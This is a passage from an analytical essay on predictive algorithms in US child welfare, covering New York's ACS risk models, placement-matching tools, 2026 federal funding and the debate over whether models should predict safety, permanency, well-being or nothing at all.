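New York City publishes an unusually complete list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. The Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) describes six tools at the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), the child welfare agency. One forecasts caseloads so that ACS can assign staff, and the other five score children.

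The best known of the five predicts severe harm, which ACS defines as a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months. It runs on the tenth day of an investigation. ACS has about 50,000 investigations a year and enough senior staff to review about 3,000 of them while they are open, so it reviews the ones with the highest scores. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores.

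A target this specific is closer than a new referral to what people fear, but it is also much rarer. *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* (Weiner and Chor, 2019) describes an earlier version in which 5.7 percent of children had such a finding within two years. At one possible cutoff, the model identified half of them and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 children, 570 would go on to have a finding. The model would flag 285 of those and about 1,130 others, so roughly one in five flagged children would have a finding. This may be acceptable when a flag leads to a second look at a case file, but it would be much harder to defend if a flag led to a removal.

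Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool that began in Florida, identifies open cases with a high estimated chance of a child's death or serious injury so that experienced staff can review them.

Some researchers have tried to predict maltreatment before anyone calls a hotline. In New Zealand, a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who later led the work in Allegheny, used welfare and child protection records to predict substantiated maltreatment by age five. The model scored young children when their families started to receive benefits. The government did not adopt the model.

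The table compares these systems with some placement and matching tools described further on.

| System | When staff would use it | Target outcome | Time window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allegheny, version 2 onward | Hotline call | Court-ordered removal | 2 years |
| SDM risk assessment | Investigation | New maltreatment or agency involvement | 12 to 24 months, depending on the state |
| Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback | Open case | Death or serious injury | 2 years in Illinois |
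| New York, severe harm | Day 10 of an investigation | Substantiated physical or sexual abuse | 24 months |
| New York, repeat maltreatment | Start, middle and end of preventive services | Substantiated abuse or neglect | 24 months |
| New York, housing | Day 14 of preventive services | Family applies and qualifies for a homeless shelter | 12 months |
| New Zealand, early model | Start of a welfare benefit, before age 2 | Substantiated maltreatment | Until age 5 |
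| CANS algorithm | Choice of placement type | Recommended level of care | None |
| Kansas matching model | Choice of foster home | Stable placement | Not reported |
| Family-Match | Choice of adoptive family | Compatibility | None |

The models in the first five rows and the New Zealand model cover nearly every stage from a child's early years to the end of preventive services, but they predict similar outcomes. The clearest example is New York's three repeat maltreatment models, which all predict whether an investigator will substantiate maltreatment in the two years after a family is scored. ACS scores families when preventive services start, to compare service providers fairly. It scores them again about 100 days later, to decide which planning meetings need a specialist, and again near the end, to find low-risk families who have been in the program a long time.

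Time windows get less attention than targets, although changing the window can change the recorded outcome from zero to one, as it did for Tess. Developers seem to treat windows as adjustable. Vice quoted the city as saying that the severe harm model used an 18-month window, while the 2019 slides and the latest list both give two years.

### What a target needs from the records

To train a model, a developer needs a label for nearly every child in the data. Events that an agency logs as part of its work provide these labels easily, because the software can treat a missing entry as a zero. That zero can be wrong. If Tess and her mother had moved to another state a month after the teacher's call, the first state's files would have shown nothing more about her, and the software would have labeled her zero, as if she had been safe.

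A questionnaire about well-being has no such default. Suppose Y is a child's score, X stands for the predictors, and R = 1 means that someone recorded a score. A model fitted to the completed questionnaires estimates E[Y | X, R = 1], the average score among children with given predictors who have a score. The developer wants E[Y | X], the average for all children with those predictors. The two are equal only if, among children with the same predictors, those with a score are doing as well on average as those without. If caseworkers mostly filled in the questionnaire for children who seemed troubled, the model would underestimate the average well-being of children with the same predictors.

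Federal policy made the first kind of record plentiful. In 1995 the federal government began to help pay for statewide case-management systems, known as SACWIS, and states that built one had to send data to NCANDS and AFCARS. Saxena and colleagues found that publications using regression models rose steeply after 1995. The resulting datasets can be far larger than the samples in federal case reviews, which cover a few dozen cases per state. New York trained and tested its current severe harm model on just over a million observations from investigations that closed between 2012 and 2022.

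The supply of records doesn't fully explain which outcomes developers choose. AFCARS holds every move and exit in foster care, so a developer could predict whether a child will still lack a permanent home after two years about as easily as whether an agency will remove a child from home, but few have done so. In New York, a working group in 2015 and 2016 considered predicting which children would go in and out of foster care, and which foster children would later become parents in child protection cases themselves. The models that ACS now lists for individual children mostly predict substantiated maltreatment.

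Allegheny's researchers could have built their model to predict injuries treated in hospital instead of removals, because they had linked the county's referrals to records from the children's hospital that most local children use. They kept removal as the target and used the hospital records to check the model. There is a good reason to hold some data back like this, since a model's target cannot also serve as an independent check on it.

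New York's housing model is the exception because it predicts homelessness, which has a lot to do with a child's well-being, rather than a finding of maltreatment or a change of legal home. ACS has 100 housing vouchers for families in preventive services. Since April 2023 it has used the model to find families who are likely to apply and qualify for a homeless shelter within a year. A service provider then meets the family to talk about its housing needs and may offer a voucher. Data on this outcome are available because the city's shelter system has to record who applies.

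The predicted outcome also fits the help an agency can offer. Weiner and Chor advise agencies to start with a service that needs a better way of choosing recipients, then pick an outcome that reflects the risks the service is meant to reduce. An agency would therefore predict homelessness to decide who gets a housing voucher and maltreatment to decide which families an investigator visits. To predict depression or school failure, it would first need something to offer the children it identified, such as therapy or tutoring. This partly explains why models tend to predict safety outcomes, since agencies make most of their urgent decisions at hotlines and during investigations.

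Some agencies score children's functioning repeatedly. A common scale is the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), on which staff rate a child's emotional needs, behavior and strengths. Where staff repeat the rating for nearly every child, a model could be trained to predict a later score. New York's caseworkers also fill in detailed family assessments covering health, coping and mental health. Washington reports that a repeat maltreatment model used at least seventy items from these assessments as predictors, out of more than 260 data points.

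Washington's interviews with thirteen Black parents whom ACS had investigated give reason for caution about such records. Several parents described signing medical releases under pressure or without understanding them, and only two knew that ACS used algorithms. Parents who fear losing their children have reason to hide depression or a relapse, and Washington argues that information gathered this way may misrepresent families. Thirteen parents are too few to show how common this is, but the same fear would affect a well-being target if its labels came from parents' answers to caseworkers.

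Policy can also reduce the number of substantiations available to train a model. New York City now sends more families down a track called CARES, its version of alternative response, which is meant to treat families more gently and involves no finding of maltreatment. ACS extended the severe harm model to these families in 2025. As more families take this track, fewer of the city's cases can end in a substantiation. A zero in the training data, which records that there was no substantiation, can then mean that the family was on a track where none was possible.

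### Placement and matching tools

Most of the fifteen placement publications in the 2020 review address a different kind of question from the risk models. The best-known tool, an algorithm based on CANS, uses ratings of a child's needs to recommend one of six levels of care: independent living, a transitional program, a foster home, specialized foster care, a group home or a residential treatment center. A team of professionals considers the recommendation along with its own view of the child. The algorithm matches a setting to the child's current needs, so it doesn't predict a future event and has no time window.

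A matching model goes further and estimates which home, among those at the right level, would suit the child. A developer can build one from a table of past placements, in which each row describes the child and the family and records whether the placement lasted. When a child comes into care, the software scores the child's match with each home and ranks the homes. Staff may still have to choose a lower-ranked home because the top-ranked one has no free bed or is too far from the child's school.

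Models that match children with foster homes have recorded outcomes for only a small fraction of the possible pairs. In a state with 1,000 children in care and 570 homes, there are 570,000 possible pairs, but at most about 1,000 are in use at any one time. Staff also don't choose those pairs at random. If they tend to send the most troubled children to their most experienced foster parents, those parents may have more placements that break down, and a model that doesn't account for this would learn to avoid them. Screening models have the same problem with children whom an agency has already helped.

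The only matching model in the review that an agency had used comes from Kansas. Saxena and colleagues single it out as the only working model in the fifty publications that was based on child welfare research rather than on predictors selected from the data. It accounts for whether siblings can stay together, how far the home is from the child's relatives, the foster parents' preferences and training, how their earlier placements went, and the caseworker's workload. Its developers reported more stable placements.

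Family-Match is software that scores how compatible prospective adoptive parents are with a child, using the parents' answers to questionnaires and information that social workers enter about the child. The nonprofit Adoption-Share built it with researchers who had worked for the dating site eHarmony.

Saxena and colleagues see matching as the way to improve children's lives instead of only reducing risk, and they recommend that researchers pursue it. A good match could well do that, for example by giving a grieving child foster parents who want to be emotionally close, or by keeping a girl near her grandmother. But the Kansas result was about stability, which is part of permanency. In a matching model's training data, Tess's single placement would count as a success, even if she were miserable at ten.

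The predictors in a matching model can therefore be much closer to well-being than its target is. Unlike a hotline model, a matching model requires the caseworker to look at what a child enjoys and needs. Whether the child ends up happier depends on how closely stability and happiness go together, and the model is built on the assumption that they do.

### New federal money in 2026

Executive Order 14359 called on ACF to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI, including for recruiting caregivers and matching them with children. ACF followed in March 2026 with an issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, which lists seven ways agencies use or could use predictive models.

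Five of the seven uses require little or no change in what the algorithms predict: hotline screening, supervision of open investigations, monitoring of families whose children remain at home, quality reviews, and assigning staff according to risk. New York's severe harm model is already used for one of these purposes, and an agency could use the same score for most of the others. ACF says that monitoring children at home would promote "safety and well-being", but a model that predicts new maltreatment would count as monitoring even if nobody knew how the children were doing.

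The other two uses, recruiting and keeping caregivers and matching them with children, need models that predict new outcomes. For recruitment and retention, a model might predict which people who inquire about fostering will finish the licensing process, or which foster parents are about to quit. Such a model scores adults who have offered to help, and a mistake does far less harm than wrongly removing a child. The outcomes are still administrative, so a foster parent who renews a license counts as a success regardless of how the children in the home are doing.

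On May 28, 2026, ACF (2026) announced $6 million for child welfare agencies to pilot predictive analytics, and presented the models as a way to reach one foster home per child in care. Agencies could use them to act faster on high-risk cases and to identify low-risk families to keep out of the system, so that fewer children would need a foster home. A familiar risk score would work for both uses, but ACF now hopes to use it to improve the ratio of foster homes to children in care.

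ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) announced ten planned awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each, for three years, open only to state, territorial and tribal agencies. Applicants could choose their own projects, but ACF listed the areas that interested it most, including improving "placement stability and long-term matches" by comparing children's strengths and needs with the characteristics of families. As in Kansas, the predictors would include information about the child's life, and the outcome would be stability. Applicants also had to explain how they would recalibrate their models and set the score at which staff should act. ACF has since made the awards to ten jurisdictions.

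Indiana's Department of Child Services is probably one of the ten, since its new pilot runs for the same length of time and has the maximum funding. According to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (December 1, 2026), the agency will spend three years and $600,000 of federal money on an algorithm to match foster children with families. Officials expect the project to involve AI. The agency wants to place children faster while the number of foster homes is shrinking. Advocates have raised concerns about bias, privacy and human oversight.

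Earlier matching tools had targets other than speed. If Indiana's developers train a model to shorten the wait for a home, a child who is placed on the first night but has to leave after three weeks will count as a success. Training it on whether the child is still in the same home a year later would make it similar to the Kansas model. They could also train it on a rating of how the child is doing after that year, but they would need comparable ratings for nearly every child the agency places.

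## The case for keeping safety and permanency as the targets

Someone can accept that Tess is miserable at ten and still think that a child protection model should not have been built to predict it. Some writers want agencies to concentrate on safety and lasting homes because they want to limit the state's power over parents, doubt that agencies can do much about schooling or health, and trust outcomes that leave a record. Some of them also think that a lasting home is the best way to give a child a good life. Most were writing about agencies, in some cases decades before the first hotline score, so applying their arguments to a model's target takes an extra step.

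### Limits on the state's power

A child protection worker can investigate a family against its will, get a court to order the parents into treatment, and take the child away. In *Replacing CPS* (2022), the Stanford law professor Michael Wald argues that the state should use these powers only against an immediate threat of serious harm, such as severe injury, sexual abuse or substantial emotional abuse. He rejects some reformers' proposal to limit the agency to "abuse" and send "neglect" elsewhere, because neither word has an agreed meaning and more children die from neglect than from abuse. He estimates that at most 10 to 20 percent of children in investigated families face this kind of serious harm. The rest may still need help with their development, which he would offer through a separate, voluntary system.

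Wald had already helped to write an exact version of this rule in the 1970s, in the IJA-ABA Joint Commission on Juvenile Justice Standards' *Standards Relating to Abuse and Neglect*. Under the Standards, a court could act only on one of six grounds:

- serious injury that a parent inflicts on purpose
- serious injury that results from conditions the parents created or from their failure to supervise
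- serious emotional damage that the parents will not have treated
- sexual abuse
- lack of medical care that the child needs to avoid serious physical harm
- delinquent acts that the parents encourage

The first two grounds, and sometimes the fifth, also covered harm that had not yet happened. Even when a ground applied, the judge had to find that intervention was necessary to protect the child in the future. The American Bar Association never adopted the Standards, because juvenile court judges wanted to keep their broad discretion.

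A tool for deciding which families to investigate should predict the harms that would justify coercion. If a hotline flagged children likely to fail at school, investigators would visit families over a problem that gave a court no grounds to act.

Several recent writers also want to keep the system's scope narrow. Perrin, in *How child welfare lost the plot*, objects to turning child protection into a "child and family wellbeing" system, because parents who only needed material help would have to get it from an agency that looks for danger and can take their children. Hughes and Rycus (2024), in *Poverty, Neglect, and Child Protection Reform*, call the change "mission creep" and trace it partly to 1996, when Congress replaced open-ended cash aid for poor families with time-limited grants. They say child protection agencies then took on families whom welfare offices used to help. Perrin admits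 it is too early to know whether the wider role draws resources away from protecting children.

Wald's rule counts against predictive risk models too. The Standards define "imminently" as within days or weeks, and the commentary calls the best techniques for predicting long-range harm "woefully inadequate". Allegheny's model predicts outcomes over two years. A defender can reply that prediction has improved since the 1970s and that a score only helps someone decide where to look. This is a good reply for New York's severe harm model, which selects open investigations for senior staff to review. It is weaker for a hotline model, because under the Standards an agency needed a warrant to visit a home against the parents' wishes, and a judge could issue one only with probable cause to believe that one of the six grounds already applied.

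Wald's rule would also exclude most of the safety targets now in use, because a new referral is not a serious harm, and neither is much of what agencies substantiate as neglect. New York's target, substantiated physical or sexual abuse, comes closer to the rule but leaves out fatal neglect. A target that followed the Standards would count serious injuries whatever their cause, along with sexual abuse and severe emotional damage that parents refuse to treat. Emotional damage is part of well-being, so the argument supports predicting severe harm rather than safety as agencies usually measure it.

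### What an agency can change

Caseworkers see little of a child's life. *Thinking About Public Policy Toward Abuse and Neglect of Children* (Wald, 1980) describes the worker in most cases as "a shadow figure, dropping in on the family occasionally". It also cites Richard DeLone's argument that economic inequality, even when the parenting is outstanding, probably puts many more children at risk of delinquency, poor schoolwork and mental health problems than abuse and neglect do. A caseworker who learns that a father is likely to injure his son can act that day, but on this view she can do little about the causes if she learns that the boy will probably fail at school.

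Perrin also wants a clear leader for each problem, because she worries that nobody will answer for a failure if everyone shares responsibility. Agencies would lead on safety and stability for children at risk of maltreatment. Families, neighbors and communities would lead on well-being, with help from ordinary safety net programs for those who need it.

But agencies don't fully control safety either. Hughes and Rycus describe a study of Arizona, which cut its lifetime limit on cash aid from 60 months to 36 in 2010 and to 24 in 2011. Substantiated neglect cases rose from 313 in July 2009 to 836 in December 2012. After controlling for other variables, the researchers found that neglect cases rose as the welfare rolls shrank. Hughes and Rycus use the study to argue for a stronger welfare system outside child protection. The study also suggests that a legislature can worsen an agency's safety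 figures even if the agency's work stays the same.

An agency has more control over whether a child stays in a violent home than over how well the child reads. The difference is much smaller for foster children, because the agency chooses where they live, which often determines which school they attend.

I think the responsibility argument works better for grading agencies than for choosing a model's target.

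It is unfair to penalize an agency for something it can't change, but a prediction can be useful whenever someone can respond to it. A hospital can't change the weather but still benefits from a heat wave forecast. Similarly, an agency could pass a prediction of school failure to a school that offers tutoring. Perrin would probably prefer the school to find those children itself, so that their parents never had to deal with child protection.

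### What a developer can check

Removals and substantiated reports are dated and documented, removals by a court order and reports by a written finding. A developer can therefore use a model to score children from past years and count how often it was right. Richard Gelles, a scholar of family violence, cited this kind of testing in the Manhattan Institute's *Creating an Effective Child Welfare System*. He named well-being as a goal alongside safety, but he argued for predictive models because developers test them against "actual data". He wrote that caseworkers' own judgment is no more accurate than chance and adds racial and class bias.

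The Standards contain a related argument about courts, that nobody can later tell whether an intervention worked unless the judge stated which harm it was meant to prevent. A developer likewise has to name a definite event for the model to predict before anyone can count its mistakes.

An agency can wrongly treat a safe child as endangered (a false positive) or an endangered child as safe (a false negative). Gelles claimed that the laws of probability make it impossible to reduce both errors, so an agency has to choose which to reduce. This is true of a single model with an adjustable cutoff. If New York had raised the cutoff on its earlier severe harm model, it would have wrongly flagged fewer children but missed more of those who went on to have a finding. A more accurate model can reduce both kinds of error, which is a large part of the reason for building one.

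A more serious problem with his argument is that caseworkers' judgment also produces the labels. If their judgment is no better than chance, a model trained on their decisions can learn little about danger. Testing will not necessarily remove a model's initial biases over time, although Gelles expected it to. Suppose two groups of children are in equal danger, but caseworkers remove children in one group from their homes more often. A model will learn to give that group higher scores, and the next year's removals will seem to confirm them.

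Defenders can answer that a removal also needs a judge's approval, and that developers can compare scores with records that caseworkers did not create, as Allegheny's researchers did with hospital injuries. That kind of evidence is needed to judge how well agency decisions track harm. Still, outsiders can find and dispute a model's errors when it predicts an event with a recorded date, which they cannot do for a well-being score that nobody recorded.

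### A lasting home as the way to well-being

A separate defense of permanency starts from well-being. In their 1973 book *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child*, excerpted online as *The Psychological Parent-Child Relationship*, law professor Joseph Goldstein, psychoanalyst Anna Freud and psychiatrist Albert Solnit argued that a child needs a "psychological parent". An adult becomes one through "day-to-day interaction, companionship, and shared experiences". This can be a biological parent, an adoptive parent or any other caring adult, but never an absent one.

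In their account, an infant first becomes attached to the person who feeds and comforts him. He then looks to that person for affection and company, and if he reliably gets them, the bond helps him develop intellectually and socially. If a different adult takes over, the child can lose skills and affections he had gained. They concluded that placement decisions should protect continuity, follow the child's sense of time, and allow for how poorly the law can supervise relationships and how hard it is to predict the distant future. Goldstein (1984), in *Interview with Joseph Goldstein*, explained the point about time by saying that an infant can't know that a placement is temporary.

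This theory favors leaving families alone if possible and acting quickly if not. In a second book, published in 1979, the three authors proposed treating a long-term carer as the child's psychological parent after 12 months if the child had arrived before the age of three, or after 24 months if the child was older. Tess's aunt, after twenty months, would not quite have qualified. Wald, reviewing the book in 1980, wanted officials to decide within 12 to 18 months whether parents could care for their child and, if they could not, to find the child a new family free of state supervision.

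Wald agreed that children need some continuous attachment but found no evidence that they need continuity "above all else". Many children seem to form several attachments or to get through a disruption without lasting harm. He also thought the 1979 book took the theory much too far. Its grounds for intervention would not have covered a child whose parents kept him chained to a bed every day, as long as they fed him and didn't severely beat him. Waters and Noyes, in *Psychological Parenting vs. Attachment Theory*, pointed out that the idea came from psychoanalysis and clinical experience and was not closely tied to the main empirical research of the time.

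In the mid-1970s the New York Coalition for Families, a group of social workers, lawyers and other professionals, also complained that the 1973 book was being used to help justify breaking up poor Black and Hispanic families. According to Peggy Davis in *The Good Mother*, removal decisions never closely followed the authors' advice against breaking up families. A rule that protects a child's bond with a new carer can do a lot of damage if the child should not have been removed.

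These objections do not refute a more modest version of the theory. If children need at least one lasting bond, an agency should avoid needless moves and long periods of uncertainty, even if it must sometimes put safety ahead of continuity. Whether permanent placement improves children's lives is a question for outcome studies.

Even the modest version only partly supports using permanency as a model's target, because a psychological parent is someone who meets a child's emotional needs, and the records show only an address and a legal status. Wald noticed that the 1979 book blurred this difference too. It seemed to treat physical custody as enough, although the first book had also required affection and stimulation.

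### Safety first or permanency first

People who accept these arguments can still disagree about foster care. Safety-first writers fear that agencies leave children in danger to keep them out of foster care. Gelles argued that agencies treat parents as their clients and make children wait to see whether their parents change. *We are not here to save children*, a Child Welfare Monitor post about deaths after agency contact in Washington, D.C., is blunter. Its title is what a trainer told new investigators there, including the post's writer, on their first day. Hughes and Rycus make a similar complaint about alternative response. They say that screeners often chose the gentler track after one phone call and that some children were harmed as a result.

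The Deseret News op-ed *What Trump's Executive Order on Foster Care Gets Wrong—and Right* (2025) supports predictive risk models and opposes radically shrinking the system. It says up to 90 percent of the families involved have substance use disorders. The Manhattan Institute's *The Radical Push to Dismantle Child Protective Services* similarly argues that extra material resources would not sufficiently reduce the risks in confirmed cases. Wald, by contrast, thinks agencies could immediately cut their reach by 50 to 80 percent without endangering the children concerned.

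The 90 percent figure does not refute Wald, since a parent can have an addiction without posing an immediate threat of serious harm. But Wald's estimate relies partly on agencies' decisions to close most cases or refer them to voluntary services. An agency can be wrong to close a case, as it may have been when it closed Tess's after the neighbor's call. Wald acknowledges that there is little research on how much harm these children suffer.

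Permanency-first officials worry more about what happens after a removal. The Standards describe children who enter "temporary" care, stay for years and often suffer serious psychological damage, and Congress had the same fear when it set deadlines in 1997. The current federal push to improve the ratio of homes to children also rewards shorter stays. The two sides often agree about adoption, and Gelles welcomed both the rise in adoptions and the shorter stays that followed the 1997 law. They are more likely to disagree about returning a child to parents who may still be dangerous.

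Two invented children show how this disagreement would change a model's target.

| What happened after the child entered care | Abused again within two years | No permanent home within twelve months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana went home after 8 months, and her father injured her in month 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben was adopted after 30 months, and nobody abused him again | 0 | 1 |

A developer who put safety first would train the model on the middle column, and caseworkers would become more cautious about sending children like Ana home. One who prioritized permanency would use the last column, where Ana is a success and Ben is the child who needed faster action.

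Even if the two sides agreed on what to predict, they might use the score differently. A screener who puts safety first would see a high predicted chance of removal as a sign of danger and a reason to investigate. Someone who sees foster care as the harm could take the same score as a reason to prevent the removal by offering the family help at home.

A developer could combine the two outcomes, but would then have to decide how much each one matters. Suppose ten children could go home now or stay in care for another 14 months. If they go home now, one will be seriously abused, and if they wait, none will. Keeping all ten in care prevents one case of abuse but adds 140 months of foster care. Sending the children home gives the better total if the developer counts a case of abuse as being as bad as 100 months in care, but keeping them in care is better if the developer counts it as being as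 bad as 200 months.

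## The case for predicting well-being and the case for not predicting at all

Some critics of current risk models want models that predict children's well-being instead. Others want agencies to stop scoring families altogether, because they object to how agencies use scores, whatever the scores predict. Both groups distrust the same records and often speak up for the same parents. They disagree about whether to predict well-being, which could give agencies new reasons to watch families that the second group wants left alone.

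### Improving lives instead of reducing risk

None of the events that a risk model predicts has happened to Tess since she moved in with her aunt, but at ten she is miserable. Saxena and colleagues base their case on children like her. They argue that a risk model can at best reduce the chance of further harm and does nothing to improve a foster child's life. They also think "risk of maltreatment" is a badly defined target, because each state has its own legal definition of maltreatment and a caseworker's decision to substantiate a report can depend on the agency's funding and caseloads.

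Critics also object to the predictors these models use. Agency files record many problems, such as earlier reports, arrests, addiction and violence, so a model uses bad facts about a family to predict another bad event. Critics call this a "deficit-based" approach. Saxena and colleagues report that child welfare workers worry it makes caseworkers think worse of families and then treat them more harshly. Only three of the 28 publications on maltreatment risk in their review used a child's strengths, such as coping skills or optimism.

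A strengths-based model would also use facts that count in a family's favor. Two mothers may have the same history of addiction, but one has a sister who takes the children whenever the mother relapses. A model that includes this fact can give the two families different scores, and probably should. It would still predict removal, though, because adding strengths changes only the predictors.

Giving the target a more positive name doesn't change much either. Suppose that a developer decides to predict success instead of failure, and defines success as staying out of foster care. Then

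P(success) = 1 − P(removal)

Refitting a probit model like Allegheny's to predict the absence of a bad outcome changes the sign of every weight but not its size, so staff see the same families ranked in reverse order. To predict success in any fuller sense, the developer needs records of things going well for families.

Hotline screeners would still need negative information about a family. If a doctor reports that a baby has a broken arm, the screener needs to know whether someone in the home has hurt a child before, whatever the family's strengths.

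Saxena and colleagues support matching children with foster parents, citing research that children are more stable when their temperament and expectations fit those of the foster parent, and that a shared cultural background makes the move less stressful. They also want foster children, foster parents and caseworkers to help define what a model should predict, which would at least keep developers from deciding this based on which data fields are filled in.

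### Testing the proposal

Child welfare researchers, among them Fred Wulczyn, Sandra Altshuler and James Gleeson, have also wanted well-being to count as much as safety and permanency. Font and Gershoff (2020), in *Foster Care*, call it the system's "third mandate" and complain that the federal government does not track it for children in care. They think an agency should find out whether the foster care it provides makes abused children safer and better off, both overall and for each child.

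They treat permanency differently than federal reviews do. For them, reaching a permanent home quickly is one component of foster care, like providing services or choosing the least restrictive setting. Agencies check whether staff carried out these components but not whether children did better as a result. An agency could therefore keep working harder at something that has no effect on children, or even harms them.

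However, Font and Gershoff support cautious use of models that predict maltreatment, not well-being. They also suggest predicting which foster children will go back to their parents. An agency could place those children with foster parents who don't want to adopt, and save those who do for children who will need a new family. Font and Gershoff recognize that caseworkers might then do less for parents who the model predicts won't get their children back, so they would pair the model with a stricter duty to help every parent. Their position shows that someone can want to judge an agency by children's well-being and still have its models predict safety or permanency.

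Saxena and colleagues praise a working example, the Kansas matching model Every Child a Priority, but it has a similar limit. A charity called TFI Family Services began developing the model in about 2012. According to KCUR's *Online Tool Helps Match Foster Children, Families* (2014), TFI asked two researchers at the University of Kansas to test it. They found that placement stability rose by 23 percent and that children went to a family two months sooner, which are both permanency results. A business center at the same university later joined TFI in forming the company that sells the tool, which is a reason to want an independent test.

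The company's managing director told KCUR that agencies wanted to improve because the stability of adoptive placements was "a federally tracked outcome". A tool that made children happier without reducing their moves would have been harder to sell. Terry Moore, one of the researchers, defended stability by saying that constant upheaval isn't good for children. That is plausible, but the test did not measure whether the children in more stable placements were doing better.

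A matching model with a well-being target could choose differently. Suppose that a nine-year-old needs a foster home and the software has two to compare, with these results for similar children in the past:

| | Home far from her school | Home near her grandmother |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placements that lasted a year | 90% | 80% |
| Average well-being score if the placement lasted | 50 | 65 |
| Average well-being score if it broke down | 30 | 30 |
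| Average for all children placed | 48 | 58 |

A model trained on stability would rank the first home higher, and one trained on the well-being score would rank the second higher. The second model still accounts for instability, because a broken placement lowers the average score to the extent that it hurts the children. This is the strongest reason to prefer a well-being target for matching, but it holds only if the score can be trusted.

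### Why some critics would stop predicting

Dorothy Roberts, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has written about race and child welfare for more than twenty years. In *Torn Apart*, which Capers (2023) reviewed in *Policing "Bad" Mothers*, she argues that the system destroys Black families and that abolishing it would make people safer. Many who agree with her avoid the term "child welfare". Glaberson (2024) uses "family policing" instead, to describe what the system does, which is to "regulate and police".

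The argument starts with who is in foster care. *Abolition Democracy* (Harcourt, 2021) quotes Roberts's figures, in which Black children were 15 percent of the nation's children and about 30 percent of those in foster care. Most children enter care because of neglect, which is often related to poverty. Faulkner's *Stop Saving Children, Start Demanding Family Involvement in Child Welfare* gives neglect as a reason for 63 percent of children in care, compared with 13 percent for physical abuse and 4 percent for sexual abuse. Faulkner concludes that most foster children have not experienced abuse and that the country should replace the system with community support such as housing, child care and food.

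Those percentages only partly support that conclusion. They show that physical and sexual abuse account for a minority of the recorded reasons for removal, but a caseworker's reason is not a full history of what happened to the child, and, as Wald pointed out, neglect kills more children than abuse does.

Agencies also offer families help, and some critics describe them as supporting and policing families at once. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that Roberts goes further and treats the support as a veneer over the policing. In *To Abolish Family Policing*, an interview in Parapraxis, she connects child protection to prisons, the war on drugs and the separation of immigrant families at the border.

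If she is right, a more accurate model is no improvement, because an agency that harms the families it investigates will do more harm if it finds them more efficiently. This objection applies even to an unbiased model. Washington, who criticizes New York's models, grants that emerging research suggests algorithms have not increased disparities for Black children, but argues that claims of fairness help to legitimize a coercive system. Abolitionists could therefore accept that a tool had narrowed a racial gap and still object to it. Proof that investigations and removals leave children better off would be harder for them to answer.

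Font and Gershoff reply that for some children the alternative to foster care is further abuse. They say that racial gaps in foster care generally mirror gaps in maltreatment and in the hardships associated with it. They also cite figures showing that the United States uses foster care at rates similar to or lower than those in Sweden and Denmark, where social benefits are more generous. That is a good reason to doubt that better benefits would make foster care unnecessary. But money may still make a difference. In Arizona, neglect cases rose as families lost cash aid.

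Children's Rights' *The Administration’s new child welfare Executive Order raises critical question* makes a narrower argument about Executive Order 14359. The group objects that the order expands predictive analytics without funding the basic support that keeps families out of the system, while cuts to Medicaid and food aid are pushing more families into hardship. It says officials too often mislabel such hardship as neglect. It asks for oversight and transparency, but does not call for an end to the models.

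Screeners would still have to make predictions if agencies abandoned the models. When someone calls about a hungry child, the screener has to guess what will happen if nobody visits, and without a model the agency relies on that guess or on a checklist. Anyone who wants to abandon the models therefore has to say how staff should choose which reports to investigate, unless they also want to get rid of the hotline or the investigations that follow it.

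### What families and workers asked for

Researchers held two sets of workshops to learn what people inside the system think of such models. The first set, described in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019), had 83 participants in the United States and New Zealand, including families with child welfare cases, agency employees and service providers. The team worked with a child protection agency and asked participants about scenarios involving particular design choices. Two of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had helped to design Allegheny's first model.

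Chouldechova (2020) reports in her slides on the workshops, *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, that participants in one scenario approved of offering home visits to young mothers. But they saw it as a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of losing their child to foster care, and as a bigger threat if the chance was 4 in 5. They were "wholly opposed" to any mention of a statistical tool in this setting.

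Brown and colleagues found that distrust of the system itself contributed a lot to people's discomfort with algorithms, and they recommended more transparency and better communication. That would be hard in the home visit scenario. Telling a mother why the agency chose her would probably frighten her, but otherwise the agency would be asking for her consent without telling her something she would want to know.

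Stapleton and colleagues thought that earlier workshops had left out the more basic question of whether agencies should use the models at all. They worked independently of any agency, although Alexandra Chouldechova was on both teams. In seven Zoom workshops, they spoke with 35 people, most of them Black or Latina women in New York or California. Fourteen were parents with personal experience of the system and 20 had worked or trained in child welfare, with some overlap.

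The researchers began each session with a ten-minute explanation. One diagram showed the early decisions in a case and where agencies use models, and another showed how a developer trains a model on old cases and applies it to a new one. The group then spent an hour discussing what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve, the pros and cons of the models, and what workers and interventions should be like in an ideal system. In the last twenty minutes, participants each wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the system, and the group made a joint list.

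In a survey, 19 of 32 people disagreed that predictive tools would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. According to the appendix, 19 people moved from neutral to disagreement between the survey before the workshop and the one after it. If these are the same 19, nobody disagreed at the start, and the opposition may be less firm than the totals suggest. But Stapleton and colleagues write that the workshops did not significantly change people's views. Participants may have understood the models better by the end, or an hour with critics of the system may have swayed them. Their distrust of child welfare agencies was more settled. Twenty-six did not trust the agencies to make unbiased decisions, one did, and no one's answer changed.

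The participants were also not representative of the people agencies deal with. Thirteen came through an organization for affected parents that trains parent advocates. The group included one former foster youth and one adoptee, and the researchers excluded anyone under 18.

Many participants still wanted to use data, but for other purposes.

| Proposed use | What the software would assess |
| --- | --- |
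| Holding the system to account | Agencies, caseworkers, people who report families, foster homes and services |
| Advising teachers and others who must report | Whether to call the hotline or a source of help |
| Directing money and services | Which families or neighborhoods need them |
| Helping parents fight a case | How other families succeeded, and whether an agency's claims about a parent are true |

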